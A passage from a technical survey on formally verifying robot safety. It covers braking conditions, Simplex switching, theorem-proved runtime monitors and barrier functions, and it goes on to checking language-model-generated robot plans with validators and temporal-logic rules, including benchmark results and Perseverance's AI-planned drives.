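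Robot programmers need some formal training to use this approach, though less than they would need to write a model by hand. The translation provides the standard properties, but programmers need to know the generated model to add their own. Foughali and colleagues considered this a limitation in 2016, and it remained one in Ingrand's work on behaviour trees. His property about landing refers to "drone/5" and "drone/8", the fifth and eighth processes in the generated Fiacre code, and these numbers may change if somebody adds a node to the tree.

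### Checking one layer with a rough model of another

LAAS has Fiacre models of both the modules and the executive, and Hippo can run them side by side. According to *PROSKILL*, however, proving properties of the combined model is unlikely to work, because each model alone already has almost too many states to verify. Some properties nevertheless depend on both the modules and the executive.

*Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* proposes an exact model of one layer with rough models of the others. Its example is the driving skill "goto", which may start only if the battery isn't critical. The robot has no way to recharge, so it should eventually stop driving for good. In temporal logic, the property is:

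- F G ¬running

This means that from some moment on, "goto" is never running again.

The roughest model of the functional level allows the modules to report anything at any time. It is easy to write, and any safety property that holds in this model also holds for all modules with the same interface. But the model checker finds a counterexample to the property about driving, a run in which the robot drives repeatedly while its battery never becomes critical. This is a false alarm, because the rough model doesn't connect driving with energy.

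One remedy is to refine the model. The researchers added two variables, the distance left to drive and the battery level, and made each metre use two units of charge. If the battery starts at 9 units, the robot can drive four metres, and the one unit left is too little for a fifth. The property holds in this model. But the model checker must now handle every combination of distance and charge, and the result depends on the consumption figure.

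The other remedy is to keep the rough model and refine the property:

- F G critical → F G ¬running

The formula now covers only runs in which the battery eventually stays critical forever. The precondition of "goto" blocks every new drive after that point, so the property holds without any extra variables. This result is weaker because the battery's discharge is now an assumption, which has to be justified separately and would be wrong for a robot with solar panels.

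The researchers tried both remedies on this one small example. They expect a combination to work best, with details added to the model only where a property needs them. Their tools generate the executive's code from its model, but programmers still write the functional level by hand. The researchers have yet to prove that the rough models match that handwritten code.

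## How are continuous motions kept safe?

Rules about named commands can't prevent every accident. A robot can obey the rule "drive only with the arm stowed" and still hit a wall. The danger depends on the robot's speed, its distance from the wall and its brakes, and the speed and distance keep changing while the command "drive forward" stays the same. R2C couldn't check those speeds on Dala, and the monitor for stop requests reported a violation only afterwards. To prevent a collision, a controller has to calculate how much room the robot needs to stop.

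### The braking condition

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall at speed v and can brake at b metres per second squared. It takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) metres while braking. If its controller makes a decision every ε seconds, the robot can travel another εv metres before the brakes engage. It may therefore keep its speed for another cycle only if its distance d from the wall satisfies:

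- d > εv + v²/(2b)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared and a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, can travel 0.2 metres before it reacts and another 1 metre while braking. It therefore needs more than 1.2 metres of clear space ahead.

If the robot may also accelerate during the cycle, it travels farther before the next decision and has more speed to lose. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give the condition for an acceleration of up to A:

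- d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + εv)

For the same speed and brakes, the required distances are:

| Cycle time | No acceleration | Acceleration of 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.02 m | 1.03 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.20 m | 1.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.00 m | 2.69 m |
| 1 s | 3.00 m | 4.75 m |

The timing analyses of robot software supply the value of ε. If ε is too small or b is too large in the formula, the robot brakes too late. For example, on a wet floor where the robot brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2.2 metres to stop, and a controller that still uses 1.2 metres will let it hit the wall.

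### Handing control to a simpler controller

When the safety condition fails, the robot is already moving, so the system must brake as well as reject the next command. In the Simplex arrangement, an unverified controller normally drives the robot, while a simpler, verified controller stands ready to take over. A verified switch chooses between them in every cycle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The unverified controller can be a learned policy that outputs motor commands, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how that controller works.

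The switch must hand control to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the robot safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible states, which satisfy all safety constraints, and recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall half a metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the robot needs a metre to stop.

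Switching only after the robot leaves the recoverable states is also too late. At 1.1 metres the robot can still stop in time, but if the unverified controller keeps control for another 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 0.9 metres, which is too short to stop in. A common solution is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts. Here the margin is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres, which gives the 1.2 metres of the braking condition.

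Braking is a suitable backup for a ground robot but not for an aircraft, which can't stop in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

Engineers disagree about whether the backup controller needs a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a powerful controller that is hard to verify, such as a neural network. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally produced unsafe commands. But more of the safety argument then depends on calculations the aircraft must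 finish in time.

### Proving the condition for all speeds and distances

A model checker can't visit every combination of speed and distance, because there are infinitely many. Mitsch and colleagues instead used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, use differential dynamic logic, in which a formula can state that every run of a program ends in a safe state, even if the program contains differential equations.

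The robot's model is a loop with two steps:

1. The controller brakes fully, stays put if the robot is already standing still, or, if the condition above holds, picks a new curve and accelerates.
2. The robot moves according to the laws of motion for at most ε seconds.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and remains true after each one. For a stationary obstacle it is:

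- d > v²/(2b)

The invariant is true at the start, when the robot is standing still at some distance from the obstacle. It also rules out a collision, because the right side is never negative. The remaining step is to show that each choice preserves the invariant.

If the robot brakes for t seconds, its speed falls to v − bt and it travels vt − bt²/2. The distance it still needs to stop falls by the same amount, from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b). Both sides of the invariant therefore shrink equally, and it stays true. If the robot stands still, nothing changes. If it accelerates, the condition ensures that there is enough room for the whole cycle and the braking afterwards.

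The proof covers all positive values of b and ε, so a team whose robot has different brakes can insert its own numbers without redoing the proof. It also covers curved motion, for which KeYmaera proves bounds, for example that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position, instead of solving the equations of motion. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the condition uses distance along one axis of the map. An obstacle 1.5 metres away on the diagonal therefore counts as 1.06 metres away, and the robot brakes earlier than it has to.

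No robot can prevent somebody from running into it, so the researchers had to decide what safety means around moving obstacles. One definition, passive safety, requires the robot to be stationary in any collision. If a person may approach at 1 metre per second, the robot in the example needs another 1.1 metres of clearance, or 2.3 metres in total, because the person can cover 1.1 metres in the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to react and stop.

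A robot can satisfy this definition by stopping directly in front of a cyclist who can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety therefore requires the robot to leave room for the other party to stop as well. If the person needs half a second to react and slows at 1 metre per second squared, the robot must leave another metre.

Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a safe robot can reach a destination. For example, it can stop inside a target region if the region is long enough for its approach speed. At 1 metre per second, with the brakes and cycle time above, the region must be more than 35 centimetres long. To prove that the robot can cross an intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle never stops there, because a vehicle parked across the road would block the robot.

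### From the proof to a monitor

The controller that runs on a robot is rarely the one that was proven safe, and real floors and motors don't exactly follow the model's equations. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, addresses both problems by deriving two runtime checks from the proven model. The controller check tests whether the model allows the unverified controller's command. The physics check tests whether the latest sensor readings agree with the model's assumptions about motion.

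Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, illustrate this with a slow robot that can set its speed almost instantly to anything between 0 and a maximum V. The core of its controller check is:

- (d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ new speed ≤ V) or new speed = 0

A robot with a maximum speed of 25 centimetres per second and a maximum cycle time ε of 0.22 seconds may drive only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away. The physics check requires that the cycle has not lasted longer than ε and that the robot has enough room to keep driving until the cycle ends. After 0.1 seconds at full speed, the remaining 0.12 seconds require 3 centimetres. If the robot started 10 centimetres from a wall, the sensor should read about 7.5 centimetres at that point. If somebody pushes a box into its path and the reading drops to 2 centimetres, the check fails because the robot needs 3.

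If the controller check fails, the monitor replaces the command with one the model permits, in this case a stop, and the safety proof still applies. If the physics check fails, the proof's assumptions are false, so the robot can still brake, but the proof no longer guarantees safety.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that these checks still use real numbers, which a computer can't represent exactly. VeriPhy turns the checks into machine code. It replaces each number with an interval of 32-bit integers that is certain to contain the true value, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If εV lies between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres and the distance is 5.5, the result is unknown, and the monitor stops the robot as if the check had failed. VeriPhy then writes the monitor in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct.

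Unlike CopilotVerifier's proofs, these proofs also show that the monitored rule prevents a collision if the model's assumptions hold. They still require trust in some components, including the cores of two theorem provers, the software that solves arithmetic problems, and the sensor and motor drivers. The unverified controller must also be unable to overwrite the monitor's memory.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small commercial robot, which started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. They gave it a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor took over when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6. The robot also stopped before reaching an obstacle that moved towards it. This shows the generated code works on real hardware, but the robot was easy to stop because its top speed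 was 25 centimetres per second.

### How often the monitor intervened

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) moved on to a simulated car that accelerates and steers. They defined safety differently, requiring the car to stay close to a planned path of lines and arcs and to obey a speed limit when it arrives at each waypoint. The car avoids collisions only if the planner has chosen a path free of obstacles.

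The safety proof took 279 manual interactions in KeYmaera X, and the proof that the car can reach its waypoint took 589. The prover carried out almost 280,000 further steps automatically. People had to do the manual work only once, because the proofs cover all values for the car's acceleration, braking, cycle time and permitted deviation.

The researchers compared several steering programs and amateur human drivers on three courses in AirSim, a driving simulator with its own model of a car's physics. The permitted deviation was 1 metre. The simplest program, called bang-bang, always steered hard left or hard right. Three others steered in proportion to the car's error in position and direction. The table gives the failure rates of the two checks for bang-bang, the slowest proportional program and the human drivers.

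| Course | Check | Bang-bang | Slowest proportional program | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | Controller | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.14% |
| | Physics | 36.8% | 8.23% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | Controller | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.61% |
| | Physics | 18.6% | 3.95% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | Controller | Did not finish | 0.2% | 0.29% |
| | Physics | Did not finish | 66% | 48% |

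The monitor seldom flagged a command. Its highest rate was 4.7%, for the fastest proportional program on the tight turns. The physics check failed far more often, because the proven model describes a simpler vehicle than the simulator does and because the car strayed from its path at high speed. More aggressive driving raised the failure rate. On the first course, the rate was about 8% for the slowest proportional program and 14% for the fastest, which averaged twice the speed.

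The car never violated the safety requirements, and every program except bang-bang finished all three courses. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the guarantees apply most of the time. This is true of the proportional programs on the first two courses, but on the fast course all three failed the physics check 66% of the time. The evidence that the car was safe there therefore comes mainly from the simulation rather than the proof. The researchers also assumed perfect sensors, so a real car with position errors would need a wider margin.

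### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

Engineers can work out the recoverable states by hand for the robot and the wall, but they need a more general method for a car that steers among other cars. One such method, online reachability analysis, computes a region in every cycle that contains every state the vehicle could reach within a certain time. The vehicle in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* switches to its safety controller if this region touches an obstacle or overlaps the region another vehicle could reach.

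The braking condition is a small example of the same calculation. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that may brake at 2 or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared travels between 19 and 20.5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. If it then brakes fully, it stops at most 1.31 metres from where it began. For a steering vehicle, the program usually has to enclose the possible states in simpler shapes, such as boxes. These shapes also contain states the vehicle can't reach, so they can cause unnecessary interventions.

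A control barrier function does most of this work before the mission. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe with room to spare and zero at the boundary. A filter then permits only commands for which h falls slowly enough:

- rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α determines how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may decrease also approaches zero, and h never becomes negative.

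For the robot and the wall, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b). If a is the acceleration, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), so the condition becomes a ≤ b(αh/v − 1). Suppose α is 1 per second and the unverified controller always requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the filter responds as follows:

| Distance | h | Acceleration the filter passes on |
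|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 1 m/s², as requested |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s², full braking |

A Simplex switch would do nothing until the robot was about 1.3 metres from the wall and then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently, and changes the requested command only as much as necessary.

The two methods differ in what they promise and what they require:

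| | Online reachability | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No collision within the computed period, or afterwards if it ends in a state that stays safe | No collision at any time, if a permitted command always exists |
| Computing during the mission | A new region every cycle, with more work for more variables and obstacles | An inequality, or a small optimisation problem if there are several commands |
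| Assumptions | Limits on how the robot and the obstacles can move | A valid function h, an accurate model and a sufficiently short cycle |

The cycle matters because the inequality applies to a single instant. Suppose the robot stands 4 millimetres from the wall. Its speed is zero, so h isn't changing and the filter permits any acceleration. If the robot accelerates towards the wall at 1 metre per second squared, it moves 5 millimetres in the next 0.1 seconds and hits it. A filter on a real robot therefore has to account for the whole next cycle, as the braking condition does. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes switching conditions of this kind, which engineers derive from barrier functions in advance. These conditions take very little time to check, but they are too restrictive if the barrier function is.

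The same work prefers Simplex for robots with limited computing power. It argues that reachability analysis takes too much computation and that safety filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between correcting a command and letting it through. But Simplex's own switch relies on a set of recoverable states, which engineers still have to obtain from a reachability analysis, a barrier function or a proof like the one for the braking condition.

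## Do these methods work when a language model writes the plan?

The braking condition protects a robot whether the command to drive comes from a classical planner, a learned policy or a person. Task rules are harder to apply to a language model's plan because they refer to things such as arms, drawers and children, and a checker needs a plan that gives these fixed names and meanings.

A classical planner searches a domain model, so every plan it returns satisfies the conditions in that model, even if the model is wrong. A language model predicts text, which doesn't guarantee that its plan will satisfy the conditions of the robot's actions, even if the prompt lists those actions. The plan might tell the robot to put a cup into a closed cupboard, leave out an argument that an action needs, or send the robot to a dishwasher that the kitchen doesn't have. The goals and constraints are also written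 in ordinary language, such as "tidy up, but don't wake the baby". A person or a program has to turn these into formulas before a validator can check the plan against them.

Invented names are the easiest of these faults to catch. A program can check every name in the plan against the list of real objects and actions, or it can block, while the model is writing, any word that wouldn't continue a legal action. But a plan made entirely of legal actions can still be impossible or dangerous.

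### How many plans are invalid or dangerous

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on 1,044 difficult tasks from DESPITE, their benchmark for robot planning. Each model received the task in PDDL, including the conditions and effects of every action and facts such as "a child is near the table", but not the conditions under which an action is dangerous. A program then replayed each plan, as validators do for classical planners, and recorded a danger whenever an action took place in a state that met its danger condition.

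| Model | Invalid plans | Valid but dangerous | Valid and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.5% | 18.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.4% | 28.3% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 0.7% | 43.0% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 47.5% | 30.9% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 96.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

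The smallest model in the table rarely produced a dangerous plan that a robot could carry out, because few of its plans could be carried out at all. To measure danger avoidance separately from planning ability, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a plan avoided danger when the program skipped over unmet conditions. Between the 3-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models, the share of valid plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, but the share that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. A check for impossible actions therefore stops fewer of the dangerous plans as models get better at planning, so rules about the dangers themselves become more important.

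These rates probably overstate the danger in everyday tasks, since the researchers chose tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. Newer models may also do better than the ones they ran in November 2025. However, the descriptions contained little besides what the task required, which made the test easier. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

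DESPITE measures how well models guess unstated dangers, not how well they follow stated rules. The program that replayed the plans found every danger, as the benchmark defines it, because it had the rules that the models lacked. A robot could run the same check before acting if someone had written the rules.

### A knife, a table and a child

One of the benchmark's examples is the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby". Suppose a two-armed robot is standing at the sink with a knife in one hand. The table has a closed drawer, and the child is near the table. The goal is that the robot no longer holds the knife. Putting something in the drawer has three conditions: the robot is at the table, it holds the object, and the drawer is open. There is also a rule about danger:

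- G ¬(robot puts knife on table ∧ child near table)

The language model's first plan is to move to the table, put the knife in the drawer and close the drawer. A translator turns the plan's sentences into three actions from the robot's list, and the checker replays them. The first action succeeds, but the second fails because the drawer is closed. The checker then returns the step number, the action and the unmet condition.

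The language model receives this message and writes a shorter plan: move to the table, then put the knife on the table. Both actions are possible and the plan reaches the goal, so a validator with only the action model would accept it. But the second step violates the temporal rule. The checker returns a counterexample consisting of the steps so far and the fact that the child is near the table.

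The next plan is to move to the table, open the drawer, put the knife inside and close it. Every condition holds and the rule stays true throughout, so the robot may begin. The first correction turned an impossible plan into a possible but dangerous one, so the checker has to examine all of each revision, not just the step it rejected before.

### Checking a program before it runs

Replaying works for a fixed list of actions. Language models often write plans as programs with loops and branches, whose course depends on what the robot observes. An early method for checking such programs comes from Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*. It has four steps:

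1. The language model, GPT-4o-mini in their experiments, receives a task and a list of functions. Some functions return an observation that is true or false, and others make the robot act.
2. A parser breaks the resulting program into a syntax tree, and fixed rules turn the tree into a state machine.
3. The tool combines this state machine with a model of the surroundings in which any observation may follow any other.
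4. A model checker searches the combination for a run that violates a rule.

The researchers asked for a program that turns right at an intersection. With X for "in the next state", their rule was:

- G (pedestrian → X ¬drive)

The first program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker found a run in which a second pedestrian appears after the stop, because its model allows any observation at any time. This program drove on despite a pedestrian when it ran on the real robot. A second program passed the check and made the turn safely.

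In another task, the robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge by asking someone there to load it. It was allowed to ask only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. One program checked for the backpack once and then asked one person after another. In the counterexample, which few testers would think to stage, the backpack is gone by the time the robot asks again, for instance because the first person has refused to help and taken it away.

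Yang and colleagues then trained the language model further on 100 programs that had passed the check. The probability of satisfying each of three driving rules rose by over 50%, to nearly 100%, and on other robots and tasks it rose by 30% on average. They do not specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points. For the driving tasks, putting one example in the prompt worked about as well as the extra training. These improvements mean fewer rejected plans, but a robot still needs to check each new one.

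Training can also teach a planner to follow rules about the order of actions. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) presents a block-stacking problem in which a trained language model followed an ordering rule that a classical solver broke. A desktop robot arm had a collision when it carried out a sequence with the same violation. This is a single selected problem, though, and the solver probably had no access to the rule, because it used an older version of PDDL that has no construct for ordering rules.

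To save work on long tasks, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem that a sequence of plans satisfies a safety property if each plan satisfies it and no step from one plan to the next violates it. This holds for rules like the one about pedestrians, which concern one state and the next. But they state it for all safety properties, and it fails for rules that depend on more of the history. For example, a plan that brings one tablet satisfies the rule "give the patient at most one tablet", and no tablet is given between two runs of that plan, but the two runs together bring two tablets. The checker has to examine the whole sequence or carry a count from one plan to the next.

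### Checking while the model is still reasoning

Many newer language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they give an answer. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, check the plans that appear along the way. Their program works as follows:

1. It lets the model reason until a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggests a change of direction.
2. It pauses and saves the state of the computation. On a side branch, the same model writes down the plan that its reasoning implies so far, in the format of the validator VAL.
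3. VAL replays this plan and returns one of three verdicts: valid, safe but short of the goal, or unsafe. If the plan is faulty, it also returns the first failing step.
4. If the plan is valid, the program stops the reasoning and returns the plan. If it is only incomplete, the model continues undisturbed. If it is unsafe, the program inserts the error into the reasoning before the model continues. After the same kind of error at three checkpoints in a row, it tells the model to reconsider the whole approach.

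The side-branch step doesn't always reproduce the reasoning correctly. The researchers compared 128 of its plans with their own reading of the reasoning, and 87.5% matched. A mistake can waste time or trigger an unnecessary correction, but it can't cause an invalid plan to pass validation, because the program returns the same plan that VAL checked.

The experiment tested three sizes of one model family on 500 problems from five standard planning domains. The table gives the share of problems for which each method produced a valid plan.

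| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Feedback after each full attempt, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checking during the reasoning helped most when combined with checking afterwards. On its own, it did slightly worse than feedback after full attempts for the middle model and slightly better for the other two.

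One reason for intervening early was that a model may find a valid plan and then abandon it after further reasoning. Without feedback, the largest model failed on 86 problems, and in 29 of them it had produced a valid plan earlier. The reported percentages imply that 27 of those 29 came from a single domain, in which an elevator carries passengers between floors. The more general weakness was that models seldom detected their errors. After an unsafe partial plan, they changed the actions they had already proposed only about a third of the time.

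"Unsafe" actions in these domains are also mainly impossible ones, such as lifting a block that has another on top, so the results are little evidence about hazards such as knives near children. The classical planner solved every problem, and a team with a complete action model would do better to use it. Xu and colleagues are interested in cases where the language model's ability to understand instructions is useful, or where a validator exists but no ready-made planner does, as in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. In VirtualHome, the middle model's success rate rose from 20% to 59%, and to 69% with further rounds. The robot would still have no valid plan for about three tasks in ten, but it can decline a task when every plan has failed the check.

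The largest model took about two minutes on average to write a plan, with or without SafeInferCom. That is acceptable before a task begins but far too slow for responding to events during the task.

### Checking each command

Xu and colleagues assume that actions always have their modelled effects and that the model contains every relevant fact. In a real kitchen, the checker might accept the plan to put the knife on the table because the child is in the garden. If the child comes in while the robot is crossing the room, only a check at the moment of the command can catch the danger.

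Paltrinieri and Ferrando's ROS 2 monitor, which kept a gripper closed during a drive, can do this without any change to its design. When the robot reaches the second step, the executive sends the arm the goal "put the knife on the table". The monitor compares this goal with the latest report from a program that detects people, and rejects the goal because the child is now near the table. It would do the same whether a person or a language model wrote the plan.

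A language model's response to a rejected command is less predictable than a hand-written executive's. A programmer can write a procedure for handling rejections, such as holding the knife still and waiting. A language model may send the same request again, or try to put the knife on a chair, which the rule about the table doesn't cover. Rules for such a planner should therefore prohibit the outcome, a knife within the child's reach, rather than one command that leads to it. The robot also needs a safe way to wait, since a new plan may take minutes.

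### Turning an instruction into a rule

A rule about the child's reach sounds simple, but there are several ways to formalise it. The accepted plan goes through these states:

| After this step | Drawer | Knife | Within the child's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the table | Closed | In the robot's hand | No |
| Open the drawer | Open | In the robot's hand | No |
| Put the knife in the drawer | Open | In the drawer | Yes |
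| Close the drawer | Closed | In the drawer | No |

Somebody might translate "don't leave the knife where the child can reach it" as G ¬reachable, meaning that the knife is never within reach. This rejects the good plan at the third step. Another translation requires only that the knife is out of reach when the plan ends. It accepts the good plan, but also one in which the robot puts the knife on the table, vacuums the living room and then comes back to put the knife away. A third translation allows the knife to be within reach for one step at a time:

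- G (reachable → X ¬reachable)

This formula accepts the drawer and rejects the vacuuming. It's probably closest to what a parent means, though a step may last a second or a minute. The checker applies each formula correctly but can't determine which one the parent intended.

Language models make such mistakes often, at least in the measurements published so far. Planetarium, a study cited by Zhang and colleagues, had models translate ordinary descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had correct syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may translate more accurately. Even if they do, any translation that describes a solvable but wrong problem would be a concern, because a planner can return a plan for that problem and a validator will confirm it.

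For the more recent DESPITE, a language model wrote 33,728 tasks with formal danger conditions and could revise each one up to five times after automatic checks. Of these tasks, 46% never passed the checks. People then rejected almost a third of the rest, including 55% of those based on social norms, because of questionable logic, incomplete dangers or implausible settings. Not all of these failures were translation errors, but they suggest that a person should review a rule written by a language model before a robot acts on it.

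RoboGuard is a safety filter in which a language model writes temporal rules for the situation and a second stage enforces them on the plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested it with instructions meant to provoke harmful plans, and traced every harmful plan that got through to an incorrect rule. The second stage had no other information for correcting the rule. More checks don't help if they all rely on the same rule, a criticism the paper makes of another system, SafePlan.

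People make these mistakes as well. One of the three driving rules that Yang and colleagues print is:

- G (¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop)

Read literally, the rule forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign when there are no pedestrians or cars. It was probably meant to forbid stopping without a reason, and it would do that if the negation in front of "stop sign" were removed. If a program that satisfies the printed rule almost every time has learned anything from it, it has learned to drive past stop signs when the road is clear.

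A practical defence is to test each new rule on a few plans whose correct verdict is obvious. An empty road with a stop sign would have exposed the error in the driving rule, and the drawer example exposes the error in the first translation of the knife rule. Such testing is manageable for a fixed set of rules that engineers write once and use on every mission, but it is harder when the robot is already holding the knife and a language model writes the rule on the spot from a parent's remark.

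### Why a learned verifier gives no proof

Xu and colleagues mention that SafeInferCom could be extended to skip the translation and have a second neural network check whether the plan matches the instruction. They add that this would weaken the guarantee.

VAL checks a plan against the definitions of its actions, so if VAL works correctly, any plan it accepts satisfies those definitions, however unusual the plan is. For a learned verifier, we know only its accuracy on a set of test plans, and the next plan may differ from all of them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that language models used as judges can give different verdicts on the same plan.

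Repeated attempts make it more likely that a dangerous plan gets past a learned verifier. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous plans, and the planner produces only dangerous plans for some task. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten plans gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With feedback, the planner changes its plan after each rejection until the verifier accepts it, which may lead the planner to the plans that the verifier wrongly accepts.

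A learned verifier is still useful if it can only reject plans. The robot then acts on a plan only when both the formal checker and the learned verifier accept it. Everything proven about the formal checker remains true, and the learned verifier may catch dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. However, it will also reject some good plans.

### Policies without a plan

Some robots have no written plan. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands directly. Given the instruction "put away the knife", it might send new joint movements many times a second, none of them labelled "open the drawer".

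A controller like R2C would receive one request to start the policy and one report when it ends. Everything in between would bypass the controller, as did the speeds that Dala's modules exchanged through a shared data area. Filters on motion still work, because they need only positions, speeds and a model of the robot's dynamics. They can keep the arm away from the child, but they would not stop a slow, smooth movement that leaves the knife beside her, because it breaks no rule about distance or speed.

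To enforce a rule about the knife, another program would have to recognise the knife, the table and the child in the images. That program is usually a neural network too, so a proof would show that if the network is right, the knife never stays within reach. Physical contact adds another difficulty, because a robot that wipes a table or closes a drawer has to touch things, and how hard it may press depends on what it is touching.

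Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, survey research on robot arms up to April 2026. They group safety methods by whether they act on the plan, on the policy as it chooses actions, or on the movement itself, and classify the evidence for each as a formal guarantee, a statistical result or an experimental observation. They find limited evidence for methods that act on the policy, and weak formal support for long tasks with much physical contact.

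Engineers can gather statistical evidence that a policy is safe, but they need many runs when accidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994). The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and engineers need to repeat the test after retraining the policy.

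Engineers can recover part of the older approach by having a planner choose among named skills, such as "open the drawer" and "put the knife in the drawer", and a separate learned policy carry out each one. They can then run the plan through a checker and give each skill a precondition. The proof still depends on the policy performing the named skill and correctly reporting any failure.

### Generated waypoints on Mars

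NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a generative model that worked from images but still produced a plan engineers could check before the robot moved. Rover planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, fixed locations usually no more than 100 metres apart where the rover takes up new instructions. For two drives in December 2025, the team instead used Anthropic's Claude vision-language models, which analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

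Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Running commands through a replica is closer to testing than to formal verification, and JPL doesn't call it formal verification. Tests cover only some cases, but this matters less for a single drive than for a program that will run thousands of times, because the engineers can simulate the exact commands they are about to send. The main uncertainty is then whether the replica matches the rover and the map matches the ground. Two successful drives show that the procedure is workable, but they are too few to estimate how often a generated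 route would be dangerous, or how often the check would catch a dangerous one.

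## Is formal verification necessary, and is it sufficient?

Besides following generated routes, Perseverance has since October 2023 used an onboard planner to schedule its driving, motor heating and sleep. A planning mistake could drain the battery or run a motor while it is too cold. The planner's developers relied mainly on manual analysis, code reviews and a long test campaign, so its success is the strongest counterexample to the claim that advanced planners need formal verification.

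### How the planner on Perseverance works

Earlier Mars rovers followed a master sequence, a list of commands with fixed times. Operators had to assume that every activity would take a long time and that the weather would be cold. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), activities on the Curiosity rover took 28% less time than predicted on average, so time and energy went unused.

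Perseverance's operators now send a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and conditions, for example that a photograph must wait until a drive has ended. The planner schedules the activities in order of priority, giving each a start time that the battery, the power supply and the other constraints allow. It never changes a start time it has already set.

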